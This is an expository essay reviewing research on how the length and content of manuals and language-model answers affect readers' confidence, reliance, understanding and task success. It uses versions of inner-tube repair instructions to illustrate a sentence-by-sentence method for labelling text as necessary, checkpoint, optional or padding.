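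Carroll and colleagues tested drafts on about 20 people. The researchers preferred to solve problems by cutting text, but sometimes they had to add it. Beginners could not see why a letter they hadn't written yet needed a name, so the researchers wrote almost half a page about it and compared it to naming a baby before the birth. They had also hoped that people would discover for themselves how to revise a document, but that didn't work, and they had to break the procedure into smaller steps.

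Sometimes the problem was word order. One draft told readers to turn the system off, but to be sure to remove all the diskettes first. People appeared to act on the sentence as they read it, so they switched the machine off before they reached the instruction about the diskettes. The researchers moved that instruction to the front of the sentence. An evaluator who only counted words would see almost no difference between the two versions.

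### Later tests of short manuals

The IBM team based its short manual on the standard one, so the short manual may have done better only because it was a second draft. *Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* (Ramsay and Oatley, 1992) partly addresses this problem because it reports a test of a newly written manual for an e-mail program. Ramsay and Oatley asked experts what would be useful to know and had novices try successive versions. They then compared the seventh version with a commercial manual, using 30 novices. The new manual had about 13% as many pages, and its readers learned 30% faster, used the program more effectively and recovered better from errors.

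But a seventh version also has the advantage over a commercial manual that its writers have learned where people get stuck by repeatedly trying it out on novices. Ramsay and Oatley's study is therefore good evidence for this method of writing manuals, and weaker evidence about length.

*Assessment of the Minimalist Approach to Computer User Documentation* (1993) has the same problem. It describes an experiment by Hans van der Meij's group in the Netherlands, in which people with a minimal manual completed about 50% more tasks in a performance test than people with a conventional one. The minimal manual went almost directly to practical skills, used authentic tasks and did not try to build a conceptual model first, all of which could have contributed to the difference.

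To measure the effect of length, an experimenter has to keep everything else about the manual the same. Black, Carroll and McGuigan (1987), in *What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective*, came closer to this with four versions of one word-processing manual. The skeletal version contained only the essential information. The lengthy version added explanation and description that the task did not need, and the rehearsal version added opportunities to practise. In the inferential version, readers had to work out some of the essential information themselves.

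The inferential version produced the best learning, especially on realistic tasks. So even among short manuals, what is left out matters, and stating every step in full isn't always the best way to teach. This finding can't safely be applied to every set of instructions, though. The short IBM manual left out details that readers could find on the word processor's screen, such as which drive to put a diskette in. Version C of the tyre instructions leaves out the check for a thorn, and nothing on the wheel prompts a novice to look for one.

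By the 1990s, many writers of computer manuals had accepted the minimal approach. Researchers then turned to refinements such as how much background information to include and how to help people with errors, according to *Drie decennia computerhandleidingen voor beginners*, a Dutch review of three decades of manuals for beginners by van der Meij, Karreman and Steehouder. These questions would make little sense if the shortest manual were always the best.

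### An experiment that favoured the longer manual

The Carnegie Mellon researchers had good reason to expect extra explanation to do harm. In ten earlier studies, students who read full textbook chapters remembered the main points less well than students who read summaries a fifth as long. This was still true when the test came a year later and when students read at home at their own pace. Reder, Charney and Morgan (1985), in *The Role of Elaborations in Learning a Skill from an Instructional Text*, review these studies and give two explanations. Elaborations take time away from the main points, and the additional facts can interfere when the reader tries to recall those points. Lost time can't fully explain the results, because students who read summaries still remembered more when both groups had equal time for each main point and the other group had extra time for the elaborations.

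A more recent classroom experiment fits this pattern. In *Students Learn More with Less Text that Covers the Same Core Topics*, from the textbook publisher zyBooks, students on a basic computing course read either a normal lesson or one with minimal text. Scores on a ten-question quiz rose by 1.1 points for students who read the normal text and by 2.4 points for those who read the minimal text.

Reder and colleagues suspected that learning a skill would be different from memorising facts. A student taking a quiz knows which fact the question calls for, but a computer user has to understand what a command does, recognise when to use it, and type it in exactly the right form. A user may know that a key repeats the last command but forget which one. Examples and further details might help with these tasks, even if they made the basic facts harder to memorise.

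The researchers adapted two manuals from IBM's documentation for its Personal Computer. Both covered the same concepts and commands for handling files and directories, but one had about 11,200 words and the other about 5,000. They also ran a near-replication with manuals of 10,605 and 3,542 words. None of the readers had used a microcomputer before. Half of them saw the task instructions before reading the manual, because people who know what they will have to do can think up relevant examples as they read. Everyone then did the tasks without the manual.

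The two manuals' readers completed similar numbers of tasks, but those with the longer manual finished in 31 minutes rather than 38 and made fewer than half as many syntax errors (commands typed in the wrong form). Seeing the tasks in advance also helped, and the longer manual's advantage depended on whether readers had seen them. This is a reason for caution with model-written instructions, since someone who asks how to change a tube usually knows exactly what the task is.

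In a second experiment, Reder and colleagues sorted the elaborations into two groups to find out which were responsible. Syntax elaborations illustrated the form of the commands, for example by showing the exact line to type. Concept elaborations explained basic ideas, such as what a directory is, and when they apply. The syntax elaborations helped both novices and experienced computer users, while the concept elaborations produced no reliable improvement for either group.

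The experiment that found "no reliable improvement" could have missed a small benefit. Whether an explanation helps also depends on what it is about. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair compared people who had learned how an unfamiliar device worked with people who had learned to operate it by rote. Both groups ended up with similarly correct procedures, but the rote group found theirs by trial and error, with much more effort. Kieras and Bovair concluded that an explanation helps to the extent that people can easily infer the operating steps from it. By that standard, much of the conceptual material in manuals would help little, because a reader can understand what a directory is and still not know what to type.

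### Cognitive load and the expertise reversal effect

Psychologists have a general theory about why the same explanation can help one reader and hinder another. A person can hold and use only a small amount of information at one time, in what is called working memory. The task itself takes up some of this capacity, which is called intrinsic load. For example, a beginner fitting a tyre has to keep track of the bead, the valve and the tube together. Poor presentation adds extraneous load, as when a diagram's labels are on another page. If extraneous load takes up too much capacity, too little is left for the task.

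With practice, people build schemas, which are organised pieces of knowledge they can use as single units. An experienced cyclist thinks "seat the bead", while a beginner has to think through several separate movements. Good instructions can substitute for schemas the reader doesn't have yet.

The redundancy effect is the harm done by information that the reader doesn't need. Before readers can ignore a superfluous explanation, they have to read it and compare it with what they already know. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning* (2023), a review, concludes that repeated content hinders people with high prior knowledge and may not hinder novices. It found only four studies of that situation.

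Support that helps a novice becomes less useful as the reader learns, and may eventually do harm. This is called the expertise reversal effect. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues, 2003) describes a case with apprentices in mechanical trades. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples did better than those who solved problems on their own. As they gained experience, the difference disappeared, and later the problem solvers learned more. In another case, inexperienced trainees learned best from a diagram with explanations written into it, while more experienced trainees did significantly better with the diagram alone.

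The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), pooled 176 results from 60 studies (with 5,924 participants, according to The eLearning Coach). Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports that more support raised scores by 0.505 standard deviations among learners with little prior knowledge and lowered them by 0.428 among learners with high prior knowledge. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with more support did better than about 69% of novices with less, and the average knowledgeable learner with less support did better than about 67% of those with more.

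These effects are moderate and opposite in direction, so the average effect would be only about 0.04 in a test that pooled equal numbers from both groups.

There is no agreed point at which a novice becomes an expert or low support becomes high, so these figures don't give a word limit. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The studies also measured learning from many kinds of teaching methods, so they don't directly show whether two extra sentences will slow a cyclist down.

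The effect is better established than the working-memory explanation for it. Researchers can't directly observe working memory being overloaded, and motivation could produce a similar pattern if knowledgeable people resent close guidance and stop paying attention. The difference matters little to an evaluator in practice, because both explanations lead to the same advice to match support to the reader.

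Added explanation did help in some studies, but the results differ on which readers benefit. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* summarises studies in which readers with little knowledge of a subject understood it better from an elaborated text, and knowledgeable readers from a less elaborated one. Reder and colleagues, however, cite a 1984 study in which elaborated texts helped only readers who already knew the subject very well. An elaboration may assume knowledge that a novice doesn't have, which gives the novice more to work out.

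The syntax examples that helped experienced computer users as well as novices may not be another exception. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that expertise, in this research, means narrow knowledge of the task at hand. Someone with years of practice on a large university computer was still new to the commands of IBM's Personal Computer, and needed to see what they looked like. Similarly, a cyclist who has changed dozens of inner tubes may be a novice with tubeless tyres.

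### Why the two manuals gave opposite results

Carroll's and Reder's results conflict much less when we compare the kinds of text each added or removed. Carroll and colleagues mostly cut overviews, repetition and descriptions of the system, and added checkpoints and ways to recover from mistakes. Reder and colleagues found a clear benefit from concrete examples of what to type, but no reliable benefit from conceptual explanation. In both projects, readers benefited from text that helped them carry out a particular action correctly.

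The experiments differ more over repetition and additional examples, where it matters whether readers still had the text. People in the IBM experiments could use the manual throughout. If they forgot how to print, they could turn back to the page on printing, so one clear statement was enough. That statement was easier to find in 45 pages than in a manual more than four times as long. In the second experiment, readers of the short manual found what they wanted in a larger share of their searches. At Carnegie Mellon, people had to work from memory, so a second example gave them another chance to remember the command.

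The two teams also measured time differently. Carroll and colleagues counted the hours people spent with the manual against it. The 31 and 38 minutes in Reder's experiment cover only the tasks, which people did after they had finished reading. The longer manual had some 6,200 additional words, which take about 26 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Saving 7 minutes a session would make up for that after about four sessions, so the longer manual suits someone who will use the computer every week but not someone who needs it once.

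These experiments don't settle how people read answers from a language model. Carroll and colleagues warned that their results might not extend beyond office workers learning office skills. Virtaluoto, Suojanen and Isohella (2021) note that present-day instructions are written in very different circumstances, because software was new to many people when Carroll developed his approach. A model's answer is also far shorter than either manual, and the reader can ask a follow-up question. Studies of people reading model answers are a better guide to how large these effects are today, but the old experiments are still useful because they distinguish between kinds of added text.

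### Back to the inner tube

For a novice with the instructions on a phone beside the wheel, the evidence favours version D over version A. D's two checkpoints work much like the prompts in the short IBM manual and target specific, likely mistakes, the kind of help that reduced errors at IBM. But no experiment described here varied checkpoints alone, so the trial of D against A would still be worth running.

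Version B is much harder to justify. Its paragraph on the three types of valve resembles the concept elaborations that produced no reliable improvement, and its advice on multi-tools is irrelevant to the task. Besides adding a minute or so of reading, the extra text makes the novice search for their place among irrelevant headings each time they look back at the phone with greasy hands. Some will start skipping text, as the beginners at IBM did, and may miss a necessary step.

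The expertise reversal effect is also a reason to expect A to do slightly better than D for experienced cyclists. But the figure of 0.428 doesn't measure how much the two checkpoints would hinder them, because it comes from studies of learning and these cyclists already know what they need to about inner tubes. If the evaluator doesn't know who is asking, D is the safer choice, because leaving out the checkpoints hurts a novice more than including them hurts an experienced cyclist.

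The answer could change if the reader wants to manage without instructions next time. Explanation is then more useful, provided the reader can work out from it what to do. A's second step is to push the beads towards the middle of the rim, but no reason is given. One more sentence could explain that the rim is deepest there, so a bead sitting in the middle leaves slack elsewhere. B doesn't include this explanation either, although it is three times as long as A. A reader who remembers it months later, when the last few centimetres of tyre won't go on, can push the rest of the bead back into the middle of the rim to get enough slack to fit the last part.

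## What longer model answers do for novices and experienced users

A longer answer can make readers more confident, improve their understanding or help them finish a task, and it can do any one of these without the others. Experiments on model answers mostly measure confidence or trust, which a researcher can ask about in a single question. Researchers need a test to measure understanding and a task to measure performance.

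In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), twelve novices and eight experts used AI to build a predictive model from data. Half of the novices produced a program that ran from start to finish, compared with two of the experts. But only one of ten novices could explain the features their model used, compared with four of seven experts. The groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much, but anyone who judged these novices' understanding by their output would have overestimated it.

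### Confidence and the ability to spot errors

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 179 people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others with a short one (about 24 to 34 words). The rest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Each question appeared about equally often in each style, so the long explanations weren't concentrated on the easier questions.

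People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident again when the explanation was long. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well a reader's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The measure, called AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that the reader gave the right one the higher rating:

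$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_R N_W}\sum_{i=1}^{N_R}\sum_{j=1}^{N_W} I(C_i > C_j) .$$

$N_R$ and $N_W$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers, $C_i$ is the reader's confidence in right answer $i$, and $C_j$ is their confidence in wrong answer $j$. The indicator $I$ is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence rating and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

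Suppose a reader rates five answers. The three right ones get 90%, 70% and 60%, and the two wrong ones get 80% and 50%. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives six pairs. The 90% rating is higher than both wrong answers' ratings, while the 70% and 60% ratings are higher than only the 50%. The right answer is rated higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is about 0.67.

Now suppose longer explanations raise every rating by ten points. The reader's average confidence goes from 70% to 80%, even though only 60% of the answers are right. The order of the ratings stays the same, so the AUC is still 0.67 and the reader is no better at deciding which answers to trust.

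Similarly, the average AUC in the experiment was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no difference between them. Both figures are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The questions were hard, and most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects. When they answered multiple-choice questions themselves with the model's help, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time.

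The models' internal probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than readers could from the explanations, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model's stated certainty (such as "I am not sure") matched its internal probability, readers got better at telling which answers were correct. Another 50 to 100 words of reasons didn't help them do this.

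These models are several generations old. Newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, so unwarranted confidence would do less harm. But a novice reading version C of the tube instructions is in much the same position as these participants and may find its length reassuring.

Errors may be easiest to spot in answers of medium length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 model-written answers to reasoning questions. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and seven contained a planted error. The estimated chance of catching an error was 54% in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones.

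This is weak evidence for an ideal length. The researchers sorted the answers into length groups afterwards instead of writing each answer at three lengths. The three groups contained only seven wrong answers in total, so one unusually obvious error could have produced the whole peak.

### Explanations and reliance

Confidence matters most when it changes what people do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers had a paragraph of explanation and some had none, so this experiment tested the presence of an explanation and not its length. The results for answers without links to sources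 were:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% |
| Rating of a right answer's justification, out of 7 | 2.58 | 5.52 |
| Rating of a wrong answer's justification, out of 7 | 2.81 | 5.51 |

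People agreed with Theta more often when it gave an explanation, whether or not its answer was right. They also agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The most worrying result for an evaluator is that readers rated the explanations for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, so a panel of such readers could not have used these ratings to tell right answers from wrong ones.

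Explanations still helped overall. They raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong, a net gain of about 3 points if right and wrong answers are equally common. If the same figures held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the gain would be $0.9 \times 11 - 0.1 \times 4.6 \approx 9.4$ points. These calculations treat all mistakes as equally serious, but people are more likely to get hurt by wrongly trusting an answer about brakes than one about Brazil.

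The drop in follow-up questions also matters for instructions, because a reader satisfied with a long answer may never ask the question that would have exposed a mistake in it. A short answer can be a reasonable start to a conversation if a puzzled reader will ask for more.

Some explanations did help people catch errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. In one, the model answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. Links to sources also gave readers something to check. When answers had no explanation, links cut agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%.

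A check helps only the people who carry it out. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a Penn State experiment in which a chatbot gave 477 people false health information. Some versions had a button for verifying it. Trust fell only among users who clicked the button, and a small warning icon alone didn't lower it. Checkpoints in instructions probably have the same limitation, since a cyclist in a hurry can read "look for trapped tube" and keep pumping without looking.

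Later experiments on explanations have had mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased people's reliance on predictions, largely wrong ones, but didn't meaningfully change their overall accuracy.

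*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its predictions and 60% for the model alone. The group with explanations also recovered from 47.5% of the model's errors, more than any other group.

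This difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, while a trivia question doesn't. A reader who doesn't know the population of Brazil has to trust the explanation. Instructions for a physical task fall in between. A novice can't tell from the page whether pushing the tyre's beads to the middle of the rim is good advice, but can see whether a tube is sticking out from under the tyre.

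### Confused students and long replies

Relying on an answer isn't the same as understanding it. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) examines understanding among students who were already confused. The data came from an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence, in which students could ask a tutor based on GPT-4o mini for programming help. They included 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student repeated a question or an error, the tutor replied, and the student wrote again.

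The tutor's replies averaged 442 words. Each additional 100 words was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding, and about 10% higher odds that it showed confusion again. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Students showed understanding after 11.7% of replies, so the average odds were $0.117/0.883 \approx 0.133$. Odds 20% lower would be 0.106, which is a probability of 9.6%, about two percentage points below the average.

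Students had about twice the odds of understanding when a reply included concrete elaboration, meaning an analogy, comparison or example, even after adjusting for the reply's length. This fits the older finding that examples of what to type helped people learn computer commands. But only 90 replies contained concrete elaboration, and about 19 of them led to understanding, so the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.5. Encouragement and sympathy had no detectable connection with either outcome. The study didn't measure whether they made students feel better.

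These results are correlational, because nobody assigned the replies at random. A student who pastes in a program with five bugs will probably get a longer reply than one who has misread a single term, and will probably still be stuck afterwards. The difficulty of the problem would then explain both the length and the confusion, and cutting the reply in half wouldn't help. Sharmin and colleagues had no measure of each problem's difficulty. The result for examples has the same weakness, since simple confusions may be the ones a tutor can easily clear up with an example.

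The measure of understanding is also indirect. It counted students who wrote something like "got it" and students who moved to a new topic without showing further confusion, some of whom may have given up. After about 62% of replies, the student showed neither understanding nor renewed confusion.

*It's Complicated* (2026) found a similar pattern in another programming course. After longer AI feedback, a student's next submission was less likely to be correct, and the student went on to make more attempts. The paper cautions that this doesn't show that shortening the feedback would help. It also cites a study in which participants preferred a standard model's explanations, even though they fixed errors faster with a fine-tuned model's.

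*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that length was the cause. It compared long general feedback, shorter feedback on a single issue, short diagnostic feedback, and no feedback beyond the computer's error messages. Students solved very similar shares of the assignments in all four conditions. The types of feedback differed in content as well as length, so a benefit from one could have hidden a harm from the other.

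In real conversations about money and health, longer model replies were even associated with fewer signs of difficulty. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 of these conversations and treated a repeated or reworded request as a sign of difficulty. Each additional word in the model's average reply was associated with about 0.3% lower odds of such a request, which compounds to roughly a quarter lower odds for an additional 100 words.

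The two findings can both be true, even though they have opposite signs. If a reply is too short to answer the question, the user will ask again, which a longer reply would have prevented. The tutoring study, by contrast, started with students who were already confused and a tutor that was already writing over 400 words at a time. Neither study measured the effect of length by itself.

Wang and colleagues found that the effect of length depended on how dense a reply was with nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the finance conversations, longer replies were associated with fewer complaints of not understanding when the density was low, and with more when it was high. A word limit based on the average would therefore be wrong for many replies.

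### Saying less to people who know more

An experienced reader can fill in details missing from an instruction that would leave a novice lost. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether people will do this when the instruction comes from a machine. In their experiment, 114 people watched changing numbers from four drones on a screen and clicked on any value that became critical, while an assistant gave spoken alerts. Before each scene, a briefing told them about either most or only a few of the upcoming problems.

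One group's assistant described every problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low", until it ran out of time. The other group's assistant took the briefing into account. If the listener already had reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, it could say only "battery low" and use the time saved to mention something unexpected.

People with the second assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for the first group. They found a right target after 95.3% of the shortened alerts, compared with 97.9% for full ones, but did so about half a second sooner. They also rated their assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8% for the first group. Ratings and performance agreed here, unlike in the plan-following study. But the second assistant didn't improve understanding, as the two groups were about equally accurate when the researchers asked afterwards which values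 had been critical.

People with little briefing gained more from the adaptive assistant's shortened alerts than well-briefed people did. Their detection rate was 74.5% with the other assistant and 86.0% with the adaptive one. For well-briefed people, the rates were 82.4% and 85.7%, a difference that could be chance. People with little briefing benefited because the adaptive assistant focused on what they didn't know. It warned participants about 94.1% of the problems missing from their briefings, compared with 38.3% for the other assistant.

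Both assistants spoke for almost the same total time, so the adaptive one didn't get better results by saying more. Das and colleagues can't say how much of the gain came from shortened wording, because their assistant also chose different problems and timed its alerts differently. It also had an unfair advantage over any chatbot because it had access to the exact contents of each person's briefing. A model that gets a one-line question about a flat tyre has no such information about what the reader knows.

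Written instructions may also gain less from this approach than speech does, because a cyclist can skip a familiar sentence on a page but can't skip ahead in a spoken alert. Some people dislike having to fill gaps. One participant in the drone experiment wrote that getting only part of an answer "slowed me down."

*Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested guidance for kitchen jobs such as making tea. The system uses smart glasses to follow the wearer's actions and displays advice when a new step begins or the current one is nearly done. Eighteen of the 20 people in the user study found it useful. Four found the guidance somewhat lengthy or excessive, and most of them had done the task before. They thought the advice was correct and well timed, but wanted less of it. One said, "it still feels intrusive to read through each time."

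This fits the expertise reversal effect, but it's a report of what a few people wanted. Eight of the 20 had done their task before, so not all of the experienced users complained. Xu and colleagues didn't try a shorter version on these users, so we don't know whether it would have made them faster or made them miss steps.

Experience can also hide bad instructions. In *Lost in Instructions*, a blind former carpenter completed 75% of one assembly task and all of another because he knew enough about how parts fit together to make up for gaps in the AI's instructions.

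### Evidence from practical tasks

No experiment from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned novices to longer or shorter model-written instructions and measured how many completed the task. The randomised trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without access to mid-2025 models, and found that access gave no significant advantage on core laboratory tasks. The evidence on particular kinds of added text is indirect.

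*Lost in Instructions* offers some support for checkpoints. It tested a format in which each step began with a summary, described the parts by touch, explained how to position them, and ended with a way to confirm the result and recover from mistakes. Blind participants needed nearly 80% fewer repeat clarifications with this format than when they had to keep prompting the AI. The format changed several things at once, so the reduction can't be attributed to the checkpoints alone.

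Optional extras, such as a second way to do a task, look riskier. For *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), one reviewer compared 20 AI-written tutorials for computer tasks with human-verified online tutorials for the same tasks. The median length was 252 words for the AI tutorials and 147 for the human-verified ones. Every AI tutorial gave at least two ways to do the task, and most of their errors were in the additional methods. One of these methods sent the reader to a menu entry from a different version of the program.

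The reviewer still preferred the AI tutorial for 17 of the 20 tasks, because the AI tutorials named the objects on the screen and used the values the task required, while four of the online tutorials left out a necessary step. The longer tutorials were better because they were more specific, even though some of the extra text introduced mistakes. This was one person's reading of tutorials written for software agents. Human novices might stop at the first method that worked and never reach the faulty one, or they might choose the faulty one because it looked easier.

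To test the effect of length, an evaluator needs a version that adds words without adding help. For the inner tube, the evaluator could compare A and D with a copy of A that has been made exactly as long as D by adding a few sentences about types of valve. If D beat A and the valve version didn't, the improvement would be due to the checkpoints. If both beat A by the same amount, the longer text might be helping in some other way, perhaps by slowing people down. Before inspecting each wheel, the evaluator should ask how sure the participant is that the tyre will still be hard in the morning. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the sentences about valves could raise that confidence without making the tyre any more likely to stay hard.

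## Sorting each sentence into necessary steps, useful support and padding

An evaluator who pads version A with sentences about valves must first judge that those sentences won't help anyone change a tube. Comparing any two answers of different lengths requires the same kind of judgment. It is best to judge each sentence separately before comparing the answers, because a short answer can seem incomplete to someone who has just read a long, tidy one.

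### What to settle before reading

The evaluator first writes down who the reader is, what they want to achieve, what tools they have and what counts as done. Here the reader is a novice at home with a flat tyre, the right new tube, tyre levers and a pump. The job is done when the wheel is back on the bicycle and the tyre is still hard the next morning. Whether a step is necessary often depends on these details. If the reader had no new tube, they would need instructions for patching the old one. If "done" meant riding to work, they would also need to check that the wheel is secure and the brake works. None of the four versions mentions these checks.

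In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) took similar care with 351,000 procedures from the web. They had a model make each goal as specific as possible and list the resources that the steps used. A more specific goal can be met in fewer ways. For example, there are far fewer good ways to give nuts a crisp candy glaze in a slow cooker than to prepare nuts in general.

Next comes a list of the steps that any successful route must contain. The evaluator should take it from a trusted guide or from someone who does the job, without looking at the answers. For the tube, the reader has to:

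- take the wheel off and let the air out
- remove the old tube
- find and remove whatever made the hole
- put in the new tube with its valve through the rim
- get the tyre back on without trapping the tube
- inflate the tyre and refit the wheel.

The list gives results rather than methods so that it doesn't penalise other methods that work. Version A tells the reader to take the tyre off completely and later put one bead back. A cyclist can instead leave one bead on the rim and feel around the inside of the tyre, so neither instruction belongs on the list.

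The evaluator then checks whether each answer includes every listed step, describes it correctly and puts it in a workable order. Omissions are easy to miss when the rest reads smoothly. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model explaining how to make cake flour from all-purpose flour. The model told the reader to measure a cup, sift it several times and store it in an airtight container. It left out replacing two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch, so the reader would still have all-purpose flour.

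A model can help with these checks, but its judgment shouldn't be final. Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models on 6,885 procedures from wikiHow. When they replaced one step with a step from another procedure, the best model identified the inserted step 71.1% of the time. When they shuffled the steps, the best model restored the original order for 63.0% of procedures, and for only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. The ordering figures somewhat understate the models' ability, because the test counted a harmless swap as a failure.

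### The deletion test

The evaluator then applies the deletion test to each sentence in the rest of the text. The test is to remove the sentence and ask what the intended reader could no longer do, notice or avoid, and the answer determines the sentence's label.

| Label | What the reader loses without the sentence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The ability to complete a listed step | Feel around the inside of the tyre for a thorn |
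| Checkpoint | A way to notice or undo a mistake | Look for any tube caught under the tyre |
| Explanation that guides a choice | The means to decide between two actions | Heavier riders need the upper end of the pressure range |
| Optional extra | Nothing the task needs, though some readers would want it | Add a light to the repair kit |
| Padding | Nothing | Here is a step-by-step guide |
| Wrong | Nothing, and the reader is better off | Lever the tyre back on with a screwdriver |

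A sentence that explains how to carry out a listed step should count as necessary for every reader, because someone who asks for a procedure presumably wants the whole procedure. The reader's experience should affect only the other labels. Otherwise the test, if applied literally, would remove almost all of A for a practised cyclist, who could change the tube without instructions.

Some sentences fit more than one category. "Work the other bead over the rim with your thumbs" gives a step, but "with your thumbs" also helps a novice avoid using a lever, which could pinch the new tube. The evaluator should split a sentence if its parts would get different labels.

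If an answer gives the tyre check twice, the reader loses nothing if either copy is deleted, so a careless evaluator might label both as padding. After deleting one, the evaluator should reread the text before testing the other.

The test also can't detect a missing step. Every sentence in a set of instructions could pass even if none of them told the reader to remove the thorn from the tyre, so the list of steps has to come first.

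A simpler scheme would sort sentences into necessary and unnecessary. For StepBench, Rahmani and colleagues told a model to remove every step that was not strictly required, intending to remove encouragement, asides and optional variations. Three annotators then checked 200 of the results, and a majority approved 81.5% of them. Pairs of annotators agreed in 84.5% to 89.5% of cases, but two people who each approved 81.5% at random would agree about 70% of the time. The larger problem for an evaluator is that strict necessity would probably rule out D's checkpoints as well, since someone could fit a tube without them.

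### Sentences that are hard to label

The evaluator has to consider both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, because most readers would come to no harm without a given safety warning. "Check that the brake works before you ride" is worth including even if 49 readers in 50 would have reconnected the brake anyway. "Always take care when using tools" is padding because it mentions no specific danger or action. A warning that comes after the dangerous step is too late for anyone who acts on each sentence as they read it, as the beginners at IBM did.

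Whether instructions for different equipment are necessary depends on the request. If the request says the bicycle has disc brakes, instructions for rim brakes are an optional extra at best. If it doesn't mention brakes, both sets may be necessary, along with a sentence explaining how to tell which kind the bicycle has. Without that sentence, a novice could easily follow the wrong set.

Reasons are useful when they help the reader adapt. For example, the depth of the rim matters only to someone choosing between pushing a stuck bead inwards and using a lever. An evaluator should label a sentence as guiding a choice only if they can name the choice, which is hard to do for "Correct tyre pressure improves performance."

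Models often end with an offer that nobody requested. "Would you like me to recommend a pump?" is normally padding, because the reader can ask for a recommendation anyway. But "If the tyre is flat again tomorrow, tell me where the hole is and I can help find the cause" works as a checkpoint, because a novice learns from it what to do if the repair fails and that the position of the hole is a clue.

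Vague sentences are the easiest to misjudge. "Make sure the tube is properly seated" sounds like a checkpoint, and an experienced cyclist can use it as a reminder. But a novice doesn't know what a badly seated tube looks like, so they can't act on it. For that reader the sentence is padding, and the evaluator should note what information is missing.

Chang and colleagues say severe vagueness can be a critical failure, a fault that prevents the reader from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable. In one of their examples, a model generated the step of cooking the nuts on low heat until the glaze thickened. The original recipe called for 15 minutes on high with the lid on, then two to three hours on low with the lid off.

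### The four versions, sentence by sentence

Each of the nine sentences in Version A explains how to carry out a listed step. Version D adds four sentences, two describing what to look for and two explaining how to fix it.

B adds 18 sentences to A. Four are about valves, eight compare levers and multi-tools, two recommend the keyring light, and two recommend weekly pressure checks. The other two are an opening sentence that introduces the guide and a closing one that says the tyre is ready to ride.

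C leaves out the tyre check and the two sentences about taking the tyre off and putting one bead back, which only the check required. Three more sentences about multi-tools bring C up to 27 sentences, the same as B.

| Version | Reader | Necessary | Checkpoint | Optional extra | Padding | Wrong | Listed steps missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Novice | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Practised | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
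| B | Novice | 9 | 0 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Practised | 9 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Novice | 6 | 0 | 19 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Practised | 6 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| D | Novice | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
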